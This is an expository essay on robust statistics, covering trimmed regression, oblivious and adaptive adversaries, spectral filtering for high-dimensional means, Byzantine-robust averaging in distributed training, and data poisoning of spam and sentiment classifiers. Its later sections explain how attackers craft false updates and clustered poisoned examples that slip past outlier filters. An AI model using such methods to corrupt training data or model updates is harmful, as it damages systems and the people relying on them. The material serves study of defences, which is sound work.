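False points can cause swamping even when their inputs are ordinary. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes yearly totals of telephone calls in Belgium from 1950 to 1973, in which a run of false totals pulls the least-squares line upwards. As a result, the false totals don't stand out, and the totals for the last three years, which are correct, look too low.

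### Searching over subsets

Least trimmed squares compares whole subsets of the data instead of relying on residuals from a fit to all of it. On the Hawkins data, this comparison favours the 65 true points, which have a total squared residual of 18.9 around their own best plane. But the alternating algorithm fails to find these points if it starts from least squares and keeps 65 points.

| Round | False points dropped, of 10 | Far true points dropped, of 4 | Ordinary true points dropped, of 61 |
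|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A fourth round changes nothing. The first fit wrongly flags the four far true points as outliers. Once they are removed, the plane tilts further until it passes through the false cluster and all ten false points return. The final subset has a total squared residual of 20.7. Fitting the true points would give a lower trimmed loss, so this failure comes from the poor start, unlike the one in the example with ten readings, where the false points gave the lower trimmed loss.

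The remedy is to run the alternating steps from many starting points. FAST-LTS, the standard program, draws small random subsets, each just large enough to determine a fit, runs the steps from each, and keeps the result with the lowest trimmed loss. A plane with three slopes and a constant needs four points, and 56 per cent of all sets of four in the Hawkins data contain no false point. The chance that ten random sets all contain a false point is about three in ten thousand. A clean start can still lead to a bad fit, but one good result is enough, because its lower loss means the program will keep it.

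Related methods also succeed on these data. Least median of squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in the same 1984 paper, minimises the median squared residual. When SAS applied it, the ten false points had large residuals and the four far true points had small ones. The penalised method in *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* rejected exactly the ten false points. In a simulation in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026), with 20 outliers among 200 cases, least squares both masked and swamped, while a robust fit did neither.

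This repair has two limits, and the first is the number of inputs. With 50 inputs and the same share of false points, only about one in 1,500 random starting sets would be clean, and with 100 inputs, about one in two million. She and Owen note that the computation needed for methods with a high breakdown point typically grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Least trimmed squares also works only if the far true points are still in the data, because they are the only evidence against the false plane. Suppose an analyst first deletes these four points, which least squares wrongly flags as outliers, and then applies least trimmed squares to the remaining 71 points, keeping 61. The 61 true points have a total squared residual of 18.1. A subset with all ten false points and 51 true ones has at most 16.5, so even a perfect search would not select the 61 true points.

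### Noise fixed without sight of the inputs

A better search does not remove every failure, and in regression what remains depends mainly on whether the corrupter can take the inputs into account. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, study a corrupter who cannot. The responses are

$$y=X\beta^*+\eta$$

where X is a table of n rows of d inputs, β* holds the true slopes, and η is the noise. The corrupter fixes η before anyone draws the inputs. A share α of its entries must be at most 1 in size, and these are the good responses. The rest can be anything. The inputs are then independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

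The theorem concerns the ordinary Huber loss, with a threshold of 2. If n is at least a constant times d/α², then with probability at least $1-2^{-d}$ the estimate satisfies

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|^2\le O\!\left(\frac{d}{\alpha^2 n}\right)$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, for any fixed α above zero, so the estimator is consistent even when 90 or 99 per cent of the responses are false. However, if one response in ten is good, the bound requires about a hundred times as many points as it would if all were good.

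The Huber loss works here, despite failing on the Hawkins data, because the corrupter did not see the inputs. Each false response still pulls on a slope with a force of up to 2 times its input, but the pull is as likely to be upwards as downwards, so n such pulls mostly cancel and leave a total of order √n for each slope. Across d slopes, this gives a net pull of length about √(nd). The αn good responses pull back with a force of about αn times the error in the slopes. The two forces balance when the error is about √(nd)/(αn), and the square of this is the bound in the theorem.

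With a single input, an even simpler method works. Dividing each response by its input gives

$$\frac{y_i}{x_i}=\beta^*+\frac{\eta_i}{x_i}$$

Since $x_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever $\eta_i$ is, the second term is symmetric about zero, so the median of the ratios converges to the true slope. d'Orsi and colleagues extend this to many inputs by taking such a median for each input in turn, subtracting the fitted part from the responses, and repeating with fresh data. Their model has no constant term, which matters because the argument relies on the inputs being symmetric. A corrupter who added a million to most house prices could ruin an estimate of the average price while leaving the slope recoverable.

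The inputs also have to be spread out. When they are not normally distributed, d'Orsi and colleagues require that no small group of points account for more than 81 per cent of the squared length of any weighted sum of the input columns. In the Hawkins data, the fourteen far points account for 98 per cent of the squared length of the third column. Some such condition is unavoidable, because if a few points carry nearly all the information about a slope, false responses at those points can destroy that information even if they fell there by chance.

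### What the missing computing power costs

A learner with unlimited computing power could sometimes need much less data. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where the good responses contain no noise. About d/α points are then enough to recover the slopes exactly, because the αn good points all lie exactly on one plane. A learner could in principle try every set of d points until it found a plane that passes through many more. There are far too many sets to try in practice, and the known fast algorithms need about d/α² points.

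For 100 inputs and one good response in a hundred, d/α is 10,000 and d/α² is a million, leaving constants aside. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that fast algorithms can't avoid the α² in the denominator. Their result covers statistical query algorithms, which use only population averages rather than individual points, each average having about the error that a sample of a given size would produce. Any such algorithm needs either a number of queries that grows faster than any power of d or answers as accurate as a sample of about √d/α² points would give. That is 100,000 points in the example, still fewer than a million, but they conjecture that d/α² is the true requirement.

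The noise in the proof takes values only on an evenly spaced grid, with gaps of about α. It is exactly zero often enough to supply the good responses, but its averages are almost the same as those of normal noise, under which the slopes are much harder to detect. An algorithm that works with averages therefore cannot use the exact zeros. The result does not rule out other kinds of fast algorithms.

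### Noise chosen after seeing the inputs

According to d'Orsi and colleagues, the error against an adaptive adversary can vanish only if the share of false responses vanishes too. We can work out the smallest achievable error ourselves in the simplest case, which has one input x with a standard normal distribution and a response $y=\beta x+\sigma z$, where z is standard normal noise. The adversary sees all the data and may replace a share ε of the responses but cannot change the inputs.

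The ratio y/x is now β + σz/x. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, for which the share of values below t is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan t$. If the true slope is some positive number b, the share of points whose input and response have opposite signs is therefore

$$P\!\left(\frac yx<0\right)=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac b\sigma$$

The adversary wants the data to look the same for slopes b and −b, which requires that this share be one half. It must therefore change the sign of a share $\tfrac1\pi\arctan(b/\sigma)$ of the responses. Setting that equal to ε gives

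$$b=\sigma\tan(\pi\varepsilon)$$

With ε = 0.1, b is about 0.32σ. About 600 of 1,000 points then have an input and a response with the same sign, and the adversary flips the sign of 100 of these responses.

Equal counts are not enough, since the whole distribution must match. The adversary achieves this by flipping each same-sign response with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-2bxy/\sigma^2}\right)$$

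Before the flips, a response y at input x is $e^{2bxy/\sigma^2}$ times as likely as −y. The rule flips half of the excess of the more likely sign, which makes y and −y equally likely at every input. If the true slope is −b, the mirror image of the rule produces the same distribution. As with the two means 0 and 0.28, no estimator can do better than the midpoint in both cases, so the smallest error it can guarantee is b, or 0.32σ when 10 per cent of responses are flipped.

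| Share of responses replaced | Error floor for the slope, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 40% | 3.1 |

The floor rises without limit as the share approaches one half. With one input, the median of the ratios attains this floor. An adversary who changes a share ε of the ratios can move their median no further than the ½ − ε or ½ + ε quantile of the clean ratios, and both quantiles lie σ tan(πε) from the true slope. So the median, which works under oblivious noise even when nearly all the responses are false, is also as good as any method against this adversary, though the adversary can still force an error.

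The false responses do not stand out, because each is the original response with its sign flipped. At 10 per cent contamination, the mean squared residual is 1.21σ² around the true line and 1.11σ² around a flat one, so the flat line fits better by least squares, and more data only make this result more certain. Trimming cannot recover the sign of the slope either, because the contaminated data are symmetric, so the slopes b and −b have the same trimmed loss whatever share of the data the learner keeps.

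The attack depends on the adversary's power to choose which responses to replace. Under the flipping rule, the chance of a flip is close to zero for inputs near zero and approaches one half for same-sign responses at inputs far from zero, where the two candidate lines are furthest apart. If the responses are instead picked at random, at the same rate ε for every input, and the adversary chooses only the false values, too few responses are replaced at those far inputs to hide the difference between the lines. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* constructs an estimator whose error against this weaker adversary falls below the usual rate of σ(√(d/n) + ε). This refutes an earlier claim that clean inputs make the problem no easier.

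Whether the adversary sees the whole sample, by contrast, matters little. The flipping rule uses only each point's input and response, along with the two candidate slopes, so an adversary could apply it to the distribution before anyone draws a sample. Such an adversary is oblivious as *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* defines the term, but not as d'Orsi and colleagues define it.

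### What alternating trimming can guarantee

Shen and Sanghavi prove how well the alternating algorithm does when only the responses are false. Their theorem for linear regression assumes that the share of true points is above some constant, that the learner keeps slightly fewer points than that share, and that n is at least of order d log d. If $\theta_t$ is the estimate after t rounds and θ* is the truth, then with high probability

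$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|\le\kappa_t\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|+c_1\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,\sigma+\frac{c_2\xi_t}{n}\sigma$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $\xi_t$ grows more slowly than n. The factor $\kappa_t$ depends on the kind of corruption. For arbitrary false responses it is at most one half, so without noise the error at least halves in each round and ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. For random false responses, $\kappa_t$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2+\sigma^2}$ (or a term of order log n/n, if that is larger). It therefore shrinks as the fit improves. When the noise is small, an error well below 1 is roughly squared in each round, as from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001.

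With noise, the last term of the bound disappears as the sample grows, but the middle term does not. For arbitrary corruption, repeated rounds reduce the guaranteed error to about $\sqrt2\,c_1\sigma$ but no further. This agrees with the floor of σ tan(πε), which is also proportional to the noise. If there is no noise, the true points lie exactly on a line, and a minority of false responses that imitate another line can be detected.

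The guarantee also does not establish consistency for random corruption. Shen and Sanghavi tested this case with 100 inputs and random false responses, averaging over 100 runs. The error of alternating trimming did not fall as the sample grew when the noise was large. When the noise was small, the method stayed close to a fit on the true points alone, except in extremely large samples. The algorithm keeps random responses that happen to fall near the fitted plane and drops true points with unusually large noise. The consistency theorem for the Huber loss does not cover this case either. Replacing a true response with a random one changes it by an amount that depends on the input, so the noise is not oblivious in the sense of d'Orsi and colleagues.

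The failure on the Hawkins data does not contradict the theorem, which requires every large enough subset of the points to carry about the same amount of information about every slope. The Hawkins data do not meet this requirement. The squares of the third input add up to 14,121 over all 75 points but only 238 over the 61 ordinary ones, so the amount of information about that input's slope depends mostly on which of the 14 far points the algorithm keeps.

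### When the false points follow a line of their own

Shen and Sanghavi also analyse structured noise, in which the data come from several groups and each group follows its own linear relation. House prices in two currencies would be an example. Their theorem gives a bound of the same form for the distance to the slopes $\theta_{(j)}$ of one group, provided that the learner keeps a smaller share of the data than that group supplies. The factor is now at most a constant times

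$$\frac{\sqrt{\|\theta_t-\theta_{(j)}\|^2+\sigma^2}}{\min_{k\ne j}\sqrt{\|\theta_t-\theta_{(k)}\|^2+\sigma^2}}$$

or, again, a term of order log n/n. This is roughly the distance from the current fit to the group in question, divided by the distance to the nearest other group. As the fit gets closer to one group, the fraction shrinks and the next round moves it closer still.

The starting point therefore matters. Starting closer to the intended group than to any other is enough when the learner keeps a large enough share of the points. If it keeps a smaller share, it has to start closer by some factor, and noise makes the condition stricter. Even a fit very near the right line may select many points from another group if the noise is high and that group is large, which moves the next fit away from the line.

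The natural starting point is a least-squares fit to all the data. In the theorem's setting, where all groups have the same distribution of inputs, this gives the most weight to the largest group. With 60 per cent of the points on the true line and 40 per cent on a false one, the fitted slope starts 40 per cent of the way from the true slope to the false one. The largest group can lose this advantage if the false points have more spread-out inputs, because least squares weights each point's evidence about the slope by the square of its input. If only 20 per cent of the points are false but their inputs have three times the standard deviation of the true ones, their weight is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 for the true points, so the fitted slope starts 69 per cent of the way to the false one.

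The theorem does not distinguish the true group from the false one. If the learner keeps 30 per cent of the data in the 60–40 example, both lines satisfy the condition on shares, and the algorithm converges to whichever line it starts close enough to. Keeping more than 40 per cent removes the guarantee for the false line, but choosing that share for this reason requires knowing in advance that the true points are the larger group.

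## Many dimensions: false points that each look ordinary

The ten false points in the Hawkins data were harmful because they agreed with one another. Such agreement is harder to detect when each data point consists of many measurements, such as readings for thousands of genes or the millions of numbers in one update to a neural network. As the number of measurements (the dimension d) grows, false points can shift the mean further while each one still looks like a clean point when examined alone.

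### Why checks on single points weaken

Suppose each of a clean point's d measurements is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the true mean is zero in every dimension. A point's squared distance from the mean is then a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so a typical clean point lies about √d from the mean. With d = 10,000, nearly all clean points are between 98 and 102 from the mean, and none are close to it.

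False points can be as far from the true mean as genuine points are, about √d in d dimensions. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* explains that if a share ε of the data lies at this distance, all in one direction, the sample mean moves by about ε√d. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, every point is about 100 from the true mean, yet the sample mean moves by 10. A false point could, for example, have the value 1 in all 10,000 measurements. Each value is only one standard deviation above the true mean, and the total distance is √10,000 = 100. Such uniform values might look odd, but values scattered around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8 also give a distance of about 100 and still move the sample mean by 6.

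Trimming the tenth of the data with the highest loss increases the error from 10 to about 11.1. A point's loss is its squared distance from the fitted mean, which has moved 10 units towards the false points. With the uniform values, each false point has a loss of 90² = 8,100, while the clean points have losses of about 10,100, give or take 140, so trimming removes only clean points. Starting from the true mean does not help. The false points are then exactly 100 away, but about half of the clean points are farther away, and the farthest tenth is again entirely clean.

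Other standard rules also fail. We can work out their errors on the same data, for a large sample:

| Rule | Distance of the estimate from the true mean |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.0 |
| Mean after trimming the tenth with the highest loss | 11.1 |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) | 11.2 |
| Trimmed mean in each dimension, dropping a tenth at each end | 12.5 |
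| Median in each dimension | 14.0 |

The median is off by only 0.14 in each dimension, and no method can guarantee a smaller error in one dimension. Over 10,000 dimensions, however, these errors combine into a distance of 14. Unlike the plain mean, the two medians and the dimension-by-dimension trimmed mean limit the harm, but that limit grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

An older estimator, the Tukey median, avoids this growth. It picks a centre close to the median of the data along every direction, including those that combine many measurements, and its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions. But computing it is NP-hard, and a related method that checks a grid of directions is infeasible when d is in the thousands, because the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

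### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a way to identify the harmful direction without trying them all. A small share of false points can move the mean far only by lying far out in a common direction, and this increases the variance along that direction. To move the mean by s, a share ε of the points must lie s/ε out on average, which adds at least

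$$\epsilon\left(\frac{s}{\epsilon}\right)^2=\frac{s^2}{\epsilon}$$

to the average squared distance from the true mean along that direction. In the example this is 10²/0.1 = 1,000. Measured from the contaminated mean, the increase is 900, so the variance along the direction is about 901. Clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction.

The covariance matrix, a table with d rows and d columns, contains the variance along every direction at once. Its top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and standard methods compute it quickly. The filter works as follows:

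1. Remove any points whose distance from a rough centre is far above √d.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which they vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the mean.
4. Otherwise remove the points that are extreme along that direction, or reduce their weight, and go back to step 2.

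In the example, the false points lie 90 above the contaminated mean along the direction the filter finds, and the clean points lie about 10 below it with a standard deviation of 1. One round removes every false point and no clean ones. When the two groups overlap, step 4 also discards some clean points, and the proof requires only that it discard more false points than clean ones.

Stopping at step 3 is safe because the mean must be accurate when the variance is small in every direction. For normal data, if the largest variance in any direction is 1 + λ, the error of the mean is at most of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}+\sqrt{\epsilon\lambda}$. The first term accounts for clean points that the adversary or the filter has removed. With λ = 900 the second term is 9.5, close to the actual error of 10, and it shrinks as the filter reduces λ. The bound holds if every subset containing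 at least a fraction 1 − ε of the clean points has nearly the right mean and variance in every direction. This is very likely once the sample size is of order d/ε².

For a large enough sample the final error is therefore

$$\|\hat\mu-\mu\|\le O\!\left(\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}\right)$$

and d affects only the amount of data needed. In the example, d/ε² is a million points and $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ is 0.15, leaving constants aside. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the bound becomes O(σ√ε), the same order as the one-dimensional floor.

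The filter can be used only if we know how much clean data should vary, because high variance in a direction might otherwise be genuine. When the covariance is unknown, Diakonikolas and colleagues apply a similar test to fourth moments, which are averages of products of four measurements. A follow-up by the same group, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), reduced the sample size this requires to order d²/ε², or ten billion points in the example. It also extended the method to data with heavier tails and tested it on real and synthetic data.

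### What the filter leaves behind

False points scattered in random directions at distance √d from the centre can be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. The harmful points that survive outlier removal are all shifted in the same direction, but only a short distance. Suppose a tenth of the points are false and have the usual spread of 1 around a shifted centre.

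| Shift of the false points along the common direction | Shift of the mean | Variance along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 901 |
| 30 | 3 | 82 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.09 |

When the false points are shifted by 3, half of them lie more than 3 beyond the true mean in the direction of the shift, compared with one clean point in 740, so the filter can still remove mostly false points. A shift of 1 is hard to detect, because even in a clean sample of a million points with 10,000 dimensions, the greatest variance in any direction is about 1.21 by chance.

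Better algorithms cannot eliminate this last error, because the one-dimensional floor of order ε applies along any direction and so holds for every d. The filter's guarantee exceeds that floor only by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, and Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence, again for statistical query algorithms, that no fast method can avoid this factor. Further improvement requires a weaker corrupter. Kalavasis and colleagues estimate the mean consistently against the noise-oblivious kind, in many dimensions as well as in one.

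### When it matters that the adversary saw the sample

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their bounds against an adaptive adversary, one who sees the sample before corrupting it. Seeing the sample makes little difference when the task is to estimate a mean in d dimensions, since an error of α takes a sample of order d/α² either way. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* proves that it does make a difference for the easier task of deciding whether the mean is zero or at least α away from zero.

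On clean data, a simple test compares the length of the sample mean with a threshold. It needs only about √d/α² points. With d = 10,000, α = 0.5 and a sample of 2,000, if the true mean is zero, random error alone gives the sample mean a squared length of about 5.00, give or take 0.07. If the true mean is 0.5 away from zero, the squared length is about 5.25.

Suppose one of the 2,000 points is false but lies at the ordinary distance of 100. An adversary who has seen the sample can place that point in the direction of the sample's own random error, which raises the squared length to about 5.22 and makes a zero mean look like a shifted one. An adversary who must choose the point before seeing the sample doesn't know that direction, so any point they choose typically changes the squared length by only about 0.002.

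More elaborate tests withstand both adversaries but need different amounts of data. Leaving logarithmic factors aside, the smallest sufficient sample against an adaptive adversary is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{d\epsilon^2}{\alpha^4}\right)$$

and against an oblivious one it is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{d\epsilon^3}{\alpha^4},\ \min\left(\frac{d^{2/3}\epsilon^{2/3}}{\alpha^{8/3}},\ \frac{d\epsilon}{\alpha^2}\right)\right)$$

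With a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and 1 per cent contamination, the formulas give about 1,000,000 points for the adaptive case and 215,000 for the oblivious one. With clean data, 100,000 would be enough, while estimating the mean to the same accuracy would take 100 million. The gap between the adaptive and oblivious cases remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add points, so it comes from seeing the data rather than being able to delete points.

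This suggests that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence. But the test that needs only 215,000 points takes far too long to run. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* also gives a fast test that works against adaptive adversaries, and evidence that no fast test can use fewer points, even against oblivious ones. The gap is compatible with the general equivalence in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* because it concerns only the amount of data, and with enough points the test succeeds against either adversary.

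### Averaging updates from many machines

Robust averages are also useful in distributed training, where many machines train one model together. In each round, a server sends out the current parameters, each machine computes an update from its own share of the data, and the server averages the updates. Researchers call a machine Byzantine if it may send anything, either because it is faulty or because an attacker controls it. A single Byzantine machine can move a plain average arbitrarily far.

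Servers can therefore replace the average with a robust rule. Some rules take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately. Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to pick a set of candidates, then takes their trimmed mean. The designers of these rules assumed that a harmful update must lie far from the honest ones.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that this assumption was wrong. Honest updates differ from one another because each machine works on different examples. False updates that all erred in the same direction passed the robust rules then in use, as long as they stayed within this normal spread. When they shifted every update from every machine by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6 to 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and from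 96.1 to 82.4 per cent on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

They then corrupted about a fifth of 51 machines and compared the rules on CIFAR-10. Accuracy started at 59.6 per cent, so the falls they report, including one of 66 per cent, must be relative to that figure rather than in percentage points.

| Averaging rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Implied final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
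| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

As in the example with 10,000 dimensions, the plain mean did best, because it dilutes the false updates. In the MNIST experiment, 24 per cent of the machines were off by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the mean by only 0.36 standard deviations. The robust rules gave the false updates more weight than their share, and Krum could output one of them unchanged. The networks were small even for 2019, so the exact figures matter less than the ranking. The plain mean is still not a defence, because a single extreme update can badly distort it.

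### Using each machine's past updates

A shift that is too small to detect in one round can add up over many. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this defeats every rule that ignores which machine sent which update in earlier rounds. Let ε be the share of false machines, σ² the variance of the honest updates, and μ the smallest curvature of the loss. With enough machines, there are problems on which the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least the order of

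$$\frac{\epsilon\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however many rounds the training lasts. This is another error floor, and it applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan alike.

Their remedy is for each machine to send a running average of its own updates, known as momentum. If $g_t$ is the machine's update in round t, it sends

$$m_t=(1-\beta)\,g_t+\beta\,m_{t-1}$$

With β = 0.99, this average covers roughly the last hundred updates. The random differences between honest machines mostly cancel, so their spread falls more than tenfold, but a persistent shift in one direction does not cancel. An attacker must now either stand out or shrink the shift to fit the narrower spread.

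The server combines these running averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v, shortens any update's difference from v to a maximum length τ, and adds the average of the shortened differences to v:

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\right)$$

Like the Huber loss, this caps the influence of a distant point without discarding it. The average squared slope of the loss over T rounds is then at most of order

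$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\epsilon\right)}$$

which goes to zero as training continues. With ten false machines among 100, the bound asks for eleven times as many rounds as with none. The proof for centred clipping allows at most 10 per cent false machines and has large constants, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 with 5 false machines out of 25, the combination came very close to training without an attacker.

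The guarantee also requires the same machines to be false in every round. If an attacker can control different machines in each round, a machine's past behavior can't show whether it is false now, and the floor again applies to every method.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that several robust rules fail even when every machine is honest. For one skewed distribution with mean 1.5, the median converges to 1.26 as the sample grows. In a version of MNIST where each digit class was half as common as the one before, training with the median, the geometric median or Krum reached only 75 per cent accuracy, which is the share of the data in the two most common classes. The rules had treated updates from the other eight classes as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

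### Large models and unequal data

The spectral filter should in principle do better than rules that treat each parameter separately, but it is hard to compute for large models. A network with a million parameters has a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that because of this computational bottleneck, practical versions of such strong methods lose their guarantee that the error stays bounded regardless of dimension. For example, if a server saved computation by filtering a million standard normal measurements in blocks of 1,000, with 10 per cent contamination, each block could still be off by 0.14, and the thousand blocks together by about 4.4.

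*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes its method as the first to combine a strong bound on the bias with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the input. In its experiments, the method nullified many existing poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The bound is stronger evidence than these experiments, because they cover known attacks, and Baruch and colleagues showed that a defense that stops known attacks can fail against a new one.

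According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), researchers now rarely analyse each averaging rule from scratch, and typically require only a bound on the distance between its result and the average of the honest machines. Simple rules remain in use where false machines are few. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the trimmed mean and the median of each parameter, and matches the accuracy of training on all the data in one place when the false share is about 1/√m. If m is the number of machines, this allows about 10 false ones in 100 or 100 in 10,000, the same square-root limit as for false points in a one-dimensional sample. For mean estimation in general, *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) still describes a trade-off between accuracy and speed. A multivariate trimmed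 mean attains the best dimension-free rate, but there is no known fast way to compute it, while the fast estimators that treat each dimension separately have errors that grow with the number of dimensions.

Many of these defences assume that honest updates cluster together, an assumption that *SpectralKrum* (2025) traces through earlier work. It is weakest in federated learning, where each machine trains on its own user's data. For example, a phone whose owner writes in an uncommon language sends updates that are skewed in the same direction every round. Averaging its past updates makes that skew clearer, just as it would for a false machine.

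## Spam and sentiment classifiers trained on poisoned data

Anyone who can send email can add examples to the data a spam filter learns from. Placing false examples in a training set to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2021) tested whether outlier removal protects real classifiers from an attacker who designs the false examples to get past it. In the later paper, a small number of false examples got past all five outlier-removal methods tested and badly damaged the classifiers.

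### The contest and the five filters

The attacker sees the clean training set, the test set and the defender's whole procedure, and adds up to 3 per cent as many false examples as there are clean ones. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which examples are false. A filter gives every example an anomaly score. The defender then drops the highest-scoring 5 per cent of each class and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

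The classifier is a support vector machine. For spam, x is the list of word counts in an email, y is +1 for spam and −1 for other mail, and the classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum θ·x. Training minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i}\max(0,\;1-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)$$

The first term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the hinge loss averaged over the examples. The loss is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and above 1 for a misclassified one, and it grows the further the example lies on the wrong side.

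The filters differ in how they score an example:

- **Distance to the class centre.** The score is the distance from the average of all examples with the same label.
- **Distance along the line between centres.** This filter ignores every direction except the one that joins the two class averages.
- **Training loss.** The defender fits a classifier to the whole mixture and scores each example by its loss, as in one round of trimming.
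- **Low-rank fit.** The defender finds a limited set of directions that account for nearly all the variation in the data. An example scores highly if much of it lies outside those directions.
- **Nearest neighbours.** The score is the distance to the fifth-nearest other example.

The defender has to fit all five to the mixture, false examples included.

### What 3 per cent of false examples did

Koh and colleagues used Enron emails labelled as spam or not spam, and IMDB film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

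| Data | Clean training examples | Distinct words | False examples added | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | about 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 750 | 12% | 29% |

Each filter was tested separately against the same false examples, and the final column gives the error with the filter that worked best for the defender. On Enron, the filters discarded about 210 examples, more than the attacker had added.

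The same filters defeated every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which had been designed to evade them. Even after one was adapted to stay within the limits of the two centre-based filters, it never raised the Enron error above 11 per cent against the training-loss and low-rank filters, because its false examples were scattered and many stood out. An attack that copied real test emails and reversed their labels was also much weaker. A defender who tested only against these attacks would have concluded that outlier removal worked.

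The damage is large for so few examples. If the defender could find the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the mixture of clean and false emails, the 124 false emails could cause at most 124 extra mistakes on the 4,137 clean ones, or 3 percentage points. This is because the best classifier for the clean emails makes at most 124 additional mistakes on the mixture, and the chosen classifier makes no more mistakes there than that one does. Koh and colleagues point out that this limit, the same ε/(1−ε) as in the college admissions example, does not hold for the losses people use in practice.

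Hinge loss has no upper limit. Suppose a poisoned email has a hinge loss of 11 under the correct classifier, and changing the weights would reduce that to 0 but raise the loss of nine clean emails from 0 to 1.1 each. The change lowers the total loss by 1.1, so training makes it, and the classifier now gets all nine clean emails wrong. Because the poisoned email now has a lower loss than the clean ones, a filter that removes high-loss emails would discard the clean ones first.

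### Why the filters missed them

One reason is that the attacker can place the false examples close together. This defeats the nearest-neighbour filter, since each false example has several others beside it. It also helps against two of the other filters. A tight group can pull the low-rank fit towards itself, and a classifier that adjusts to fit one example in the group also fits the rest, so the adjustment improves the overall fit more than it would for a single stray example. This is the same masking effect as with the ten clustered points in the Hawkins data, but here the attacker creates it deliberately.

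Bunching the examples might be expected to weaken the attack, but Koh and colleagues prove that it need not. Their theorem covers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, and assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If some set of accepted false examples leads the defender to a particular classifier, then copies of just two distinct examples, one in each class, lead to the same classifier without increasing the total number. (The theorem allows fractional copies, and real filters shift a little when the data change, so in practice the match is approximate.)

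The other reason concerns the training-loss filter. As in the regression examples, the false examples have already pulled the fitted model towards themselves. An attacker can therefore pick a bad classifier that still fits most of the training data and choose false examples that it fits well. If training produces a classifier close to this one, the false examples have low loss. One of the attacks reached an Enron error of 23.7 per cent even against the most effective of the five filters when it chose examples this way, but only 10 per cent against the training-loss filter when it did not.

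The two centre-based filters are harder to distort at this level of contamination, because 3 per cent of the data cannot move a class average far when the filter also removes distant examples. The attacker instead kept the poisoned examples inside the region the filters accept, which is large because an email can contain any of thousands of words.

### Why stronger regularisation can make matters worse

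On Enron, the error against the distance-to-centre filter generally rose as Koh and colleagues increased the regularisation strength λ from 0.009 to 0.9, even though regularisation limits how far any one example can move the weights and so seems a natural defence. The filter uses only the examples' positions, so it removed the same ones each time, and the increase in error must have come from the training.

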